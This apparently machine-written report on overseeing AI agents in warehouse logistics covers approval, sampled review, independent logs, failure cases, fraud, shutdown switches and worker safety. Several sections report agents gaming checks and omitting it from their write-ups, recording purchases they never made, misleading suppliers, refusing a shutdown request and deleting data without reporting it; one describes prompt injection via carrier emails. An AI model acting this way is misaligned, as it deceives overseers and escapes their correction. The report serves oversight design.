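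The score leaves out the cost of people's time. Giving people the final say added 0.052 to the AI's score, or 5.2% of a product's best possible profit. If each weekly decision costs $3 in staff time and delay, that comes to $156 a year, which the gain covers only if the product's best possible profit exceeds $3,000 a year. Many products in a large warehouse earn less than that. The gain could also be much smaller for a company whose orders nearly always arrive.

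These results are compatible with the Beer Game tests in which agents beat student teams that had no AI to advise them. In the classroom experiment, the AI alone also scored slightly higher than people who had only the formula, although that difference may be due to chance. The best results in the classroom came from people who used an AI's advice and kept the final say, an arrangement the Beer Game comparison didn't include.

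### When staff override software at work

Research in companies is less favourable to human overrides. Most of it concerns demand forecasts, which planners have adjusted by hand for decades. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that adjustments typically reduced errors for only slightly more than half of the products.

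*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that small adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate and large ones tended to improve them, according to Baek and colleagues' summary. A large change probably has a specific reason behind it, such as a customer closing a branch, while a planner who changes 100 to 103 rarely knows anything that justifies the difference.

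Fildes and Goodwin list some poor reasons for adjusting a forecast, including optimism and a large error in the previous forecast. Optimism would help explain why, in *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), reductions to a forecast generally worked better than increases.

Store managers also depart from software recommendations when placing orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment with software that recommended when and how much to order. Managers repeatedly put off orders it recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that overrides at a large retailer improved forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain, but made them worse when managers were under pressure from others in the business.

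Warehouse workers override software as well. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*. Alibaba's software specifies the box for each order and how to arrange the items. The packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, some because they had information the software lacked and found a better solution, and others because they found the instructions too complicated to follow exactly. Overall, the departures slowed packing.

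Sun and colleagues built a version of the software that predicted when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, packers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the packages that the new version targeted, compared with 29.5% under the old version. Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%. A company can also use overrides to improve an agent, because repeated corrections of one kind suggest a fault in the agent's data or instructions.

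None of these studies involved language-model agents, but they suggest some rules for approval. A planner who changes an agent's order should write down what the agent didn't know. The company can forbid changes below a certain size, such as 10%, so that the planner either accepts the order or makes a larger correction. It should also record both the agent's quantity and the planner's, and check a few weeks later which was closer to what it needed. If one planner's changes usually make orders worse, requiring that planner's approval less often would save time and improve the orders.

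### Approving thousands of decisions

People can easily underestimate how long approval takes. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes a pharmaceutical company that held 17 meetings a month to review forecasts, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. At a retailer in the same research, four people were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week and adjusted about 8% of them. If they split the forecasts evenly and each worked 40 hours a week, they would have about 22 seconds per forecast. Spending three minutes on each would take more than 30 people.

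If a company requires approval but doesn't hire people to review the proposals, they get approved without being checked. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal this. If 1% of an agent's proposals are bad, a careful planner accepts about 99% of them, and a planner who reads none accepts 100%. Time per decision is a better clue, because a planner who approves 60 purchases in five minutes can't have checked the stock behind each one.

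The company can measure how often planners catch bad proposals by deliberately adding some to the queue, such as an order for paper that is already on the way. The software should block these even if the planner accepts them. If the planner catches 35 out of 50, the detection rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. The company can use the measured rate to decide where approval is worthwhile, and repeat the test when the workload rises. Staff should know about the tests, or they may reasonably see them as a trap.

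Monitoring takes time too. If an agent carries out 60 actions an hour and a supervisor needs 20 seconds to look at each, monitoring takes a third of the supervisor's day. A dock supervisor who also has trucks to unload will miss some of the agent's actions.

### What a report after action should contain

A useful report lets someone who wasn't there judge the decision in a minute or two and, if it was bad, reverse it. For the late paper truck, it could look like this:

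| Entry | Example | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Data the agent saw | Carrier's email of 07:40; three pallets in stock; customer orders for five; free dock time at 14:30 | Copies saved when the agent read them |
| Action | Appointment moved from 09:00 to 14:30, at 07:42 | TMS |
| Rule that permitted it | Free dock time, same site, same day; version 3 of the limits | The program that checks the agent's requests |
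| Value | Two pallets for customers; $50 loss if wrong | ERP system and the company's own rating |
| Alternative | Van from the other warehouse, $180 | The agent |
| Deadline for reversal | 13:30, the last time to book a van instead | A rule the company set in advance |

The company has to save the data when the agent acts, because its systems keep changing. By Wednesday morning, the warehouse management system (WMS) shows more than 20 pallets of paper, and a reviewer who sees only that figure can't tell why the truck was urgent. Saved data also lets the reviewer distinguish a bad decision from bad information. If the WMS showed three pallets but the shelf held one, the agent made a sensible choice based on a wrong count, and someone needs to fix the count.

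The rule shows whether the agent stayed within its authority. If no rule permitted an action, the company has a control failure to investigate, even if the action turned out well. The version number matters because limits change, so an action the company allows in June may have been forbidden in May.

The value lets a reviewer start with the decisions that could cost most. It should include the likely loss as well as the price.

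Reviewers also need to know what else the agent could have done, because the best available choice sometimes turns out badly. If the truck breaks down at noon and the orders leave two pallets short, moving the appointment may still have been the right decision at 07:42. That decision is harder to defend if a van was available for $20. The agent can list the alternatives, but it may miss some, so reviewers should occasionally look for others.

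### How long a decision can wait for review

The deadline for reversal is the last moment at which undoing an action still prevents most of the harm. It may come before the software stops accepting changes. The supervisor could still cancel the 14:30 appointment in the TMS at 14:15. But a van needs two hours to fetch the paper and workers need half an hour to load it, so a van sent after 13:30 would be too late for the 16:00 orders.

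The company can use these deadlines to decide how often someone must read the reports. If the agent acts just after one review, nobody sees the action until the next, and correcting it takes more time. The interval between reviews plus the correction time must be shorter than the reversal period. The paper truck's period runs from 07:42 to 13:30, almost six hours. A supervisor who reads the list every four hours and needs ten minutes to book a van can act in time, but a daily report would come too late. The list should show actions in order of deadline, nearest first.

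Some actions leave too little time to reverse them, such as promising a delivery that a customer acts on at once or booking a van that leaves minutes later. Changing a record won't bring back stock that workers destroyed because the agent marked it as expired. If the agent emails one depositor a competitor's stock levels, no one can take the information back.

Undoing an agent's stock correction is useful only until other software or people start to act on the new count. If the ordering software reads the stock records at 18:00 each evening, someone has to restore the old count before then.

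A company can sometimes create a reversal period by delaying the effect of an action. For example, an agent could queue purchase orders all day, and a planner could review the list at 16:00. The software would then send the orders to suppliers at 16:30, except any the planner had cancelled. The delay makes little difference if the supplier only processes orders overnight, but it would defeat the purpose of booking an urgent van.

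If a delay isn't possible, the company has to require approval in advance, set a limit low enough that it can afford the loss, or ban the action.

Irreversible harm appears to make up a small but serious share of public complaints about AI agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified user reports, classifies 3.4% of the incidents as irreversible or critical and another 17.1% as having a real cost to recover. The reports come from public posts, many of them probably by programmers, and people are more likely to write about dramatic failures, so the shares in a warehouse could be quite different.

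### How many decisions to check

Nobody can read every report when a large warehouse's agents make 10,000 decisions a month. A random sample gives a good idea of how the agents are doing for much less work. If a share q of decisions is bad and reviewers recognise every bad decision they see, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of decisions that are bad | 50 checks | 300 checks |
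|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

If 1% of the agents' decisions are bad, checking 50 will probably reveal none of them, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the agents make no mistakes. Checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad decision, but this falls to 88% if reviewers recognise only 70% of the bad decisions they see. The company would then need 427 checks to get back to 95%.

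Checking a sample of 300 decisions a month takes 15 hours at three minutes each, while checking all 10,000 would take 500 hours. But a sample this small can only be used to estimate the error rate, and it leaves most errors uncorrected. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions are bad, reviewers will find three of them on average and miss the other 97. The estimate is also rough, since three bad decisions in 300 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

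Every decision needs the same chance of being selected for review. Suppose a faulty data feed causes all 100 of a month's bad decisions on one of its 20 working days. Checking 15 random decisions from each day gives the reviewer about a 97% chance of finding at least one, compared with 5% if the reviewer does all 300 checks on one randomly chosen day.

Some evidence suggests that bad decisions cluster when agents learn from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. The experiments measured how often agents cheated by taking a shortcut to pass an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

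Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A reviewer who finds a bad shortcut should therefore delete the entry as well as mark it wrong when a warehouse's agents share a record of past cases, as Amazon's ticket agent does with its own earlier findings. The reviewer should then check other decisions by agents that had read the entry.

Random checks tend to miss rare, expensive mistakes, so the company should review all high-value decisions. If 200 of the 10,000 decisions could each lose more than $150, reviewing those 200 takes ten hours a month. Where a decision can only be reversed before a deadline, reviewers should see it before then.

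Automatic alerts can search the remaining decisions for suspicious patterns:

- several van bookings at $195 to $199, just under a $200 limit
- stock that the agent sends to another site and brings back within a week
- repeated corrections that all lower the count of the same product
- a ticket that the agent closes without looking up the stock

Alerts also flag many good decisions. Suppose they catch 80% of the bad decisions and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones. If 100 of 10,000 decisions are bad, the alerts flag 80 bad ones and 198 good ones, so about seven in ten alerts are false. If reviewers start to dismiss alerts by habit, the company has the same problem as with approvals. Even so, checking all 278 alerts takes about 14 hours and finds far more bad decisions than the random sample does.

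The random sample is still necessary because alerts only catch patterns that somebody has thought of. The company should draw it from all 10,000 decisions, including those that triggered an alert, and calculate the error rate from the sample alone. Adding the cases reviewed because of alerts would make the agents look worse than they are. The three kinds of review together take about 39 hours a month, a little less than one person's working week.

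### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

The sample of decisions has to come from the WMS, the TMS and the other systems in which the agent acts. A sample taken from the agent's reports would miss any action the agent left out. The reports may also be wrong. For example, a language model can write that it has moved an appointment when the TMS rejected the request.

Capable agents also present their work too favourably. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models tried to invent a better way of training AI. Both struggled, and repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.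 Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue but omitted facts that mattered. A warehouse agent could similarly ask for three counts of the same shelf and report only the one that matches the ledger.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes a case in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without filing a report. Neither Epoch AI nor Gray Swan tested logistics work, so a company can't use these rates to predict cheating in its warehouse,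 but they are a good reason to check a specific model before relying on what it reports.

Asking an agent whether it broke a rule isn't a reliable check. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and every model tried to cheat in some runs. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models didn't consistently admit this when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, so a company can't rely on reading it to catch rule-breaking.

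Independent logs are more promising. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, 25 of which also involved some deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught them all. However, the list can only include incidents that somebody discovered, so it would omit any agent that successfully hid what it had done.

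A company that uses such logs denies the agent's user account permission to edit or delete entries. A simple program then compares the agent's report with the systems' records. An action that appears in the report but not in the TMS probably failed. If the TMS shows an action that the report omits, the omission needs an explanation and should trigger an alert. The report is still useful for the agent's reasons and the alternatives it considered, which the TMS doesn't record.

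Even a complete log doesn't show whether a stock count is correct, because the WMS only stores the numbers it receives. If the agent changes the count of paper from three pallets to 30, the log will accurately show the change, the time and the account, but someone has to count the pallets on the shelf to check the new number.

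## How agents fail in live logistics work

An AI agent can stay within all its limits and still cause a missed delivery, because it acts on records that may be wrong and that it can't check against the actual stock. A clerk with the same records would make the same mistake, but an agent works faster and may have moved goods and written to customers before anyone notices. Companies publish very little about such failures, so much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a language model ran a small shop or café.

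### A miscounted pallet, hour by hour

Suppose the paper distributor has five pallets of printer paper on a Thursday morning, and one customer's order for all five is due to leave at 16:00. A worker counting stock scans one pallet twice and reports six. The agent is allowed to correct a count by up to two pallets, so it changes the figure in the WMS from five to six. The table gives the counts after each event.

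| Time | Event | Pallets in the WMS | Pallets on the shelf | Check that would have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:15 | The agent raises the count | 6 | 5 | The WMS rejects a second scan of the same pallet label |
| 08:10 | The agent sees a spare pallet and orders its transfer to the other warehouse | 6 | 5 | Nobody may transfer added stock until a second person has counted it |
| 09:00 | A worker loads the pallet onto the daily shuttle | 5 | 4 | The scanner asks how many pallets remain |
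| 14:30 | Workers find only four pallets for the order of five | 1 | 0 | Staff collect the order before 13:30, when a van could still help |
| 15:10 | The agent promises the customer the fifth pallet on Friday's 08:00 truck | 1 | 0 | The WMS blocks stock that workers have failed to find |
| Friday 08:00 | The truck leaves without the pallet | 1 | 0 | |

The agent stayed within its limits. The distributor recounts a sample of corrections the next day, but by then the customer is waiting. The 09:00 check probably adds the least work, because the worker is already at the shelf. The WMS shows that five pallets should remain, but the worker sees four, so the supervisor can hold the shuttle.

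By 14:30 it was too late for a van to save the afternoon order. But if anyone had known the shelf was empty, a van could still have brought the pallet back from the other warehouse that evening for $180, in time for Friday's truck.

The distributor requires a planner to approve promises to customers, but that might not have helped, because a planner who checked the WMS at 15:10 would have seen one pallet in stock and approved. Approval only works here if the planner also sees that workers looked for the pallet and couldn't find it.

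### Why the evidence comes from small shops

Detailed public accounts of a language-model agent failing in a live warehouse are hard to find. Warehouse operators are unlikely to want customers to know that they lost track of their goods, and their contracts may forbid publishing such incidents. Vendors have no reason to publicize their agents' errors either. Some companies may not even know that an agent was responsible, because human error can also cause a pallet to go missing. The lack of published incidents is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely fail.

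Managers said the staffing software in use at Amazon's warehouses might not account for urgency and would pull workers away from areas that needed extra hands, according to *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026). Reports don't describe the software as a language-model agent, and no figures show how much delay this caused.

The experiments are much better documented. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests agents by giving them real businesses, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes how the agent chose the stock, set the prices, answered customers and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After a customer questioned its discount codes, it said it would end them, but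 it was offering them again within days.

Newer models and better tools helped. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), on the second phase, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that people probably couldn't run the vending business much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His company has an interest in that view, but simulations also show strong results. On its *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of about $15,500 over a simulated year.

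Agents have done worse at running more complicated businesses. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) describes a Stockholm café managed by an agent based on Google's Gemini. Within weeks of opening, the café had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the money went on one-time setup costs. At a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent, the balance fell from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months, according to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

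These businesses differ from a warehouse in ways that could make an agent look worse or better. The first office shop had storage for about 30 of each product, and many customers were trying to trick the agent for fun. The agent also had authority over most of the business, with no new defences against manipulation. A logistics agent with narrow permissions should avoid many of those losses. But a missing pallet among thousands of storage places can stay missing for months, whereas anyone can see that a small fridge is empty. The experiments show which mistakes agents make, but not how often they would make them in a warehouse.

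### Five failures and their first signs

| Failure | Cause | First visible sign | How it spreads | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stock data accepted as true | A miscount, a late update or a false note | A shelf that doesn't match the record | Orders, transfers and promises all use the number | Count the goods before other software uses a changed number |
| A local saving that causes delay elsewhere | The agent sees one department's costs | Overtime or a queue in another department | Each new saving lengthens the queue | Judge the agent by total cost |
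| A promise the warehouse can't keep | The agent answers before reserving goods and transport | An incomplete order | Staff take goods from other orders to keep the promise | Reserve first, then promise |
| One faulty rule across many shipments | A wrong unit, an old price or a misread instruction | A sudden change in the mix of shipments | The agent applies the rule every time | Try new rules on a few shipments |
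| Agents reacting to each other | Several agents control the same stock | Goods that return to where they started | Each correction triggers another | Give one program the final decision |

PYMNTS's *Physical AI Rewrites the Economics of the Backorder* (2026) notes that warehouses traditionally checked their stock just twice a year, so errors could stay hidden for months. If the WMS lists an item that isn't there, the company accepts orders it can't ship.

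Agents also create false records. Before a conference, about 25 Fortune journalists asked a purchasing agent called Vendo for supplies. Lichtenberg describes how dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. In a warehouse, staff who relied on such a record might not reorder until the shelf was empty. An order should therefore count as placed only when the supplier's confirmation reaches the ERP system.

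The Stockholm café's agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. It also bought too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' deadlines on others. An Andon Labs employee told AP that the likely cause was the limited amount of text the model could process at once. When old orders dropped out of that text, the agent no longer took them into account. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the San Francisco agent had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote, under which it dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. A company can avoid this by keeping open orders and limits in a database that the software checks before every action.

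Telling an agent to be sceptical only partly protects it from wrong information. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which researchers gave an agent plausible but wrong advice. Its pass rate on a set of computer tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning the agent to watch for bad suggestions recovered some of the loss. A wrong stock count may be even harder to spot than the user's bad advice in this test, because it is just a number.

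An agent can save one department money while costing the company more overall, and the saving can look like a success for weeks. Suppose a transport agent moves ten loads a day to a carrier that charges $30 less per load. The transport management system shows a saving of $300 a day. But the new carrier's trucks arrive ninety minutes late, and twelve dock workers paid $25 an hour wait for them, which costs $450 a day. The company loses $150 a day, but the cost of the waiting appears in the warehouse's budget instead of the transport department's. nVision Global, which audits freight bills, gives similar examples, such as a cheaper carrier that damages more goods. It has no data on how often agents make such choices.

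In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added a manager agent, partly to stop the shopkeeper agent from giving money away. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which offset much of the reduction. A company that tracked only discounts would have missed this.

An agent can also score well on a narrow measure by doing very little. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three recent models each ran five new online businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge a new business, but a logistics company can get a similar ranking if it scores agents only on errors, because an agent that passes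 every difficult case to staff will score best.

The office shop's first agent tended to quote low prices and optimistic delivery times. Anthropic then required it to check both with its research tools before answering. The quoted prices and delivery times went up but were more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most. In a warehouse, two customers may ask for the same goods. If five pallets are in stock and two customers each want four, an agent that only looks up the stock could accept both orders. The WMS should therefore also reserve the pallets, and the TMS should confirm a truck, before the agent replies.

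A faulty rule can waste a lot of money through errors too small to reach a spending limit. Suppose an agent sends boxes over 20 kg by pallet freight, which costs $6 more per box, and one customer records weights in pounds. A 30-pound box weighs under 14 kg, but the agent reads it as 30 kg and sends it by freight. With 300 such boxes a day, the company wastes $1,800 a day. If nobody notices until the carrier's monthly invoice arrives after 20 working days, the company has lost $36,000. Checking the first 20 shipments by hand would take about an hour and reveal the error on the first day. An alert when freight's share of shipments suddenly jumps would catch a rule that goes wrong later.

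Agents can also undo each other's work even when each does its job correctly. Suppose one warehouse holds ten pallets of paper and another holds six, and each has an agent that tries to keep at least ten. The second warehouse's agent requests four pallets. That leaves the first with six, so the next day its agent requests four back. Each van trip costs $180, so a transfer every working day costs $900 a week without increasing sales at either warehouse. Unlike agent bullwhip, this doesn't require random variation in the agents' decisions. A single program that divides the stock between both sites would stop it, and so would a rule against reversing a transfer within a week.

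Adding a second agent to check the first is less reliable, especially if both use the same model. When an Anthropic employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither the shopkeeper agent nor its manager agent objected. Another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots. The manager also approved about eight of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused.

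### Deception by outsiders

AI agents give criminals a new way to deceive logistics companies. A message can contain instructions meant for the agent's language model, such as a line telling it to release a load without the usual check. Companies also still face frauds that predate agents, such as someone posing as a real carrier to collect a load or sending a forged delivery document or invoice.

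Agents have a mixed record against tricks like these. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal journalists test its shopkeeper, and they talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). In Anthropic's own office, an employee claimed without evidence that a group of colleagues had voted for a particular name for the manager agent. The shopkeeper believed this and ended up announcing that a member of staff was now the chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

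The agent Vendo did better in 2026. A Fortune editor used AI to forge a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior staff and presented a request as official, and Vendo refused the request. That is encouraging, but one refusal is weak evidence that it would refuse other forgeries, since a fraudster can keep changing the letter until one version works.

Ordinary software or a person, rather than the agent, must therefore decide whether an identity or payment check has passed. The agent can still collect documents and point out anything odd.

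| Event | Check outside the agent |
|---|---|
| A new carrier asks for a load | An employee looks it up in the official register and calls the number listed there |
| A driver comes to collect goods | The gate requires a one-time code that the TMS sent to the booked carrier |
| A supplier asks to change its bank details | An employee calls a number already on file, and the agent's account can't edit the details |
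| An invoice arrives | The ERP system compares it with the purchase order and the goods that workers counted in |
| A message asks to redirect a depositor's goods | An employee confirms it with a known contact at the depositor |

The phone number used to verify an emailed request has to come from the company's own files or an official register, because a forged email will probably include a number that the forger answers. In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic didn't give the AI shopkeeper access to a payment system, so every purchase had to involve a person. Requiring this for every purchase is strict for a busy warehouse, but it makes sense for first payments to a new supplier.

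A company can also separate reading from acting. One program reads a carrier's email and fills in a form with the load number and the new arrival time. Ordinary code checks that the load exists, that it belongs to that carrier and that the time is plausible. The agent that books appointments receives only the form, which has no field that could carry a hidden instruction to release another load. A false but plausible arrival time can still get through, so the company still needs its limits on losses.

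Agents sometimes deceive outsiders too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models misled suppliers in simulated businesses. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A logistics agent that did this could lose its owner money and a supplier. The comparison of invoices, orders and received goods should also flag discrepancies that benefit the company, such as unpaid or duplicate deliveries.

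### Stopping an agent and recovering

A company should be able to stop an agent without the agent's cooperation. During the Fortune test, a journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. It may have been right to refuse, since a stranger could make the same request to disrupt a business. But the person in charge needs a switch that removes the agent's permission to change anything in the WMS, TMS and ERP system, and holds any requests still waiting to be sent. Otherwise a purchase order queued at 11:55 could reach the supplier at 12:05, after everyone thinks the agent has stopped.

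Some failures happen too fast for anyone to switch the agent off in time. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. To recover from a similar deletion, a warehouse needs recent backups stored where the agent's account can't delete them.

Staff then need a list of unfinished work, sorted by deadline and taken from the systems rather than the agent's notes. It should include trucks without a dock time, unanswered messages, goods in transit between sites and promises to customers. In the paper example, the promise for Friday at 08:00 would be near the top, and a supervisor who saw it on Thursday evening could still send a van.

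Correcting the records is harder than restoring old ones. If the distributor found the counting error on Thursday evening, staff should block new orders and transfers of the affected product, count what is on the shelf and enter that number in the WMS. They can then work through the agent's actions since the first error to find other records and promises that relied on it. Changing the WMS back to the original five pallets would make the record even more wrong, because the shelf is empty. Restoring a full backup from that morning would also erase every real delivery and shipment since then.

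Goods that the agent has moved don't always need to go back. If the warehouse that received a pallet needs it for its own customers, returning it would only move the shortage. The company should decide where each item is most useful now, and tell affected customers the new delivery date once workers have found the goods and a truck is booked.

People on the warehouse floor often notice a problem first. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the café's agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff objected, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Workers need to be able to report problems easily and pause a task, even if they can't switch off the whole agent.

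Recovery also takes enough people who still know how to do the work. Suppose an agent makes 600 decisions a day and a trained planner needs three minutes for each. Doing them by hand would take 30 hours, or almost four planners working eight-hour shifts. If the company has kept only one planner, that person can handle 160, and the other 440 pile up each day the agent is off. The company should decide in advance which 160 matter most and which of the rest a fixed rule could handle temporarily. It could also borrow former planners from other jobs, as long as they still have logins and know the current procedures.

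If staff run one site without the agent for an ordinary working day every few months, the company learns whether the plan works, how long each task takes, and which skills people have lost.

After an error, an agent shouldn't restart until someone has found the cause or added a check that would prevent the same error. The agent may not be able to explain what went wrong. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes a household shopping agent that bought 72 eggs nobody had asked for. When asked why, it first suggested that it had misread the shopping list, which didn't include eggs, and then said it had added them for no reason. A warehouse that gets a similar answer can still require approval for that kind of order and let the agent go back to moving dock appointments.

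## Workers' safety and legal responsibility

An AI agent can contribute to an injury without controlling any machine, because it can decide how fast people work, which tasks they do and which vehicles pass near them. Which laws apply depends mainly on what the agent decides, and several of the European laws have not taken effect yet.

### How a software decision reaches a worker

Suppose orders at the paper distributor are running late, and an agent responds by raising the picking target from 100 to 130 items an hour. Over a seven-hour shift, each picker reaches and lifts 210 more times. The WMS shows the higher output the same day, but a shoulder injury may take weeks to appear, and nobody may connect it with the new target.

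Moving people between tasks carries a similar risk. An agent that sends a packer to unload a trailer may have no record that the packer has already lifted boxes for four hours or has a bad back.

Changes to vehicle traffic can cause accidents more directly. When the late paper truck arrives at 14:30, forklifts have to take two pallets straight across the dock, where another crew may be on foot. If forklift trips and foot traffic through an area both double, chance encounters between forklifts and people roughly quadruple.

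The company can set limits for all of this, such as a maximum picking rate, a maximum time on one task, and areas closed to forklifts while people are working there. Safety staff should choose the limits with the workers who do the job, and the warehouse management system (WMS) should enforce them. The formula for deciding when approval pays for itself is unsuitable here because it would weigh an injury against a few dollars of a supervisor's time.

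### Why an agent shouldn't control safety functions

In a driverless warehouse vehicle, planning software chooses the destination and route, while separate safety functions stop the vehicle from hitting people. These functions typically use a laser scanner to monitor a zone in front of the vehicle. If someone enters the zone, a dedicated controller applies the brakes, regardless of the planning software's commands. The manufacturer tests the safety functions with particular settings and has to show that they very rarely fail.

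The zone has to be longer than the vehicle's stopping distance, which is

distance = v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time of the controls and a the braking rate. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle stops in about 1.6 metres. A two-metre zone is long enough. At 2 metres per second it needs 2.6 metres, so an agent that raised the speed by a third to catch up on late orders could cause a vehicle to hit someone it had detected in time.

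An agent should not be able to change the scanner zones, the maximum speed, the emergency stops or the locks on safety gates. It can ask the fleet software to bring a pallet to door 4, but that software should not be able to send commands to the safety controller. A language model's answers vary from run to run and an outsider can manipulate it by email, so a manufacturer would struggle to show that a safety function controlled by the model almost never fails. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an article by an outside contributor, takes the same position.

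An agent's planning can endanger workers even when vehicles have safety functions. A scanner can't detect that a picker is exhausted, and many forklifts have human drivers and no automatic braking. If an agent keeps sending vehicles through a crowded aisle, they will stop constantly, and a manager under pressure may ask an engineer to shrink the zones that trigger the stops.

### Injuries and work rates in automated warehouses

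The best available evidence is about robots rather than language-model agents, but robots also change how fast and how repetitively people work. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses. It covered more than 140 warehouses, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls that kept people off work. They had 77% more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains, which often led to lighter duties but no missed work.

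Robots can raise or lower the total number of injuries, depending on the ratio of severe to non-severe injuries beforehand. If a traditional warehouse has 50 severe and 50 non-severe injuries, these percentages would give a robotic one 30 severe and about 89 non-severe injuries, or about 119 instead of 100. The total falls only if severe injuries were originally almost twice as common as non-severe ones.

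George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. This timing suggests the pace of work is part of the cause. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites found the work less exhausting but more repetitive, and some reported picking targets two to three times as high as at traditional sites. People who post about their jobs may not be typical. The study covered one company's warehouses and found an association, which other differences between the sites could partly explain.

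Older figures seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor, a labour law blog, cites a union coalition's finding that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54% more than its other sites. Different definitions of a serious injury probably explain much of the discrepancy. The HELP Committee, which is responsible for labour in the US Senate, cites a rate of 6.6 serious injuries per 100 Amazon warehouse workers, but this includes injuries that only led to modified duties. Burtch and colleagues count many of those as non-severe. If the union coalition used the committee's definition, a rise in strains would have raised its 2019 figure.

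Amazon calls the union and Senate findings flawed and based on outdated data. The company says its worldwide rate of recorded incidents has fallen by 43% since 2019 and its rate of injuries causing missed work by 70%, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on BBC reporting. These figures don't separate robotic sites from traditional ones, so they don't show whether robots helped.

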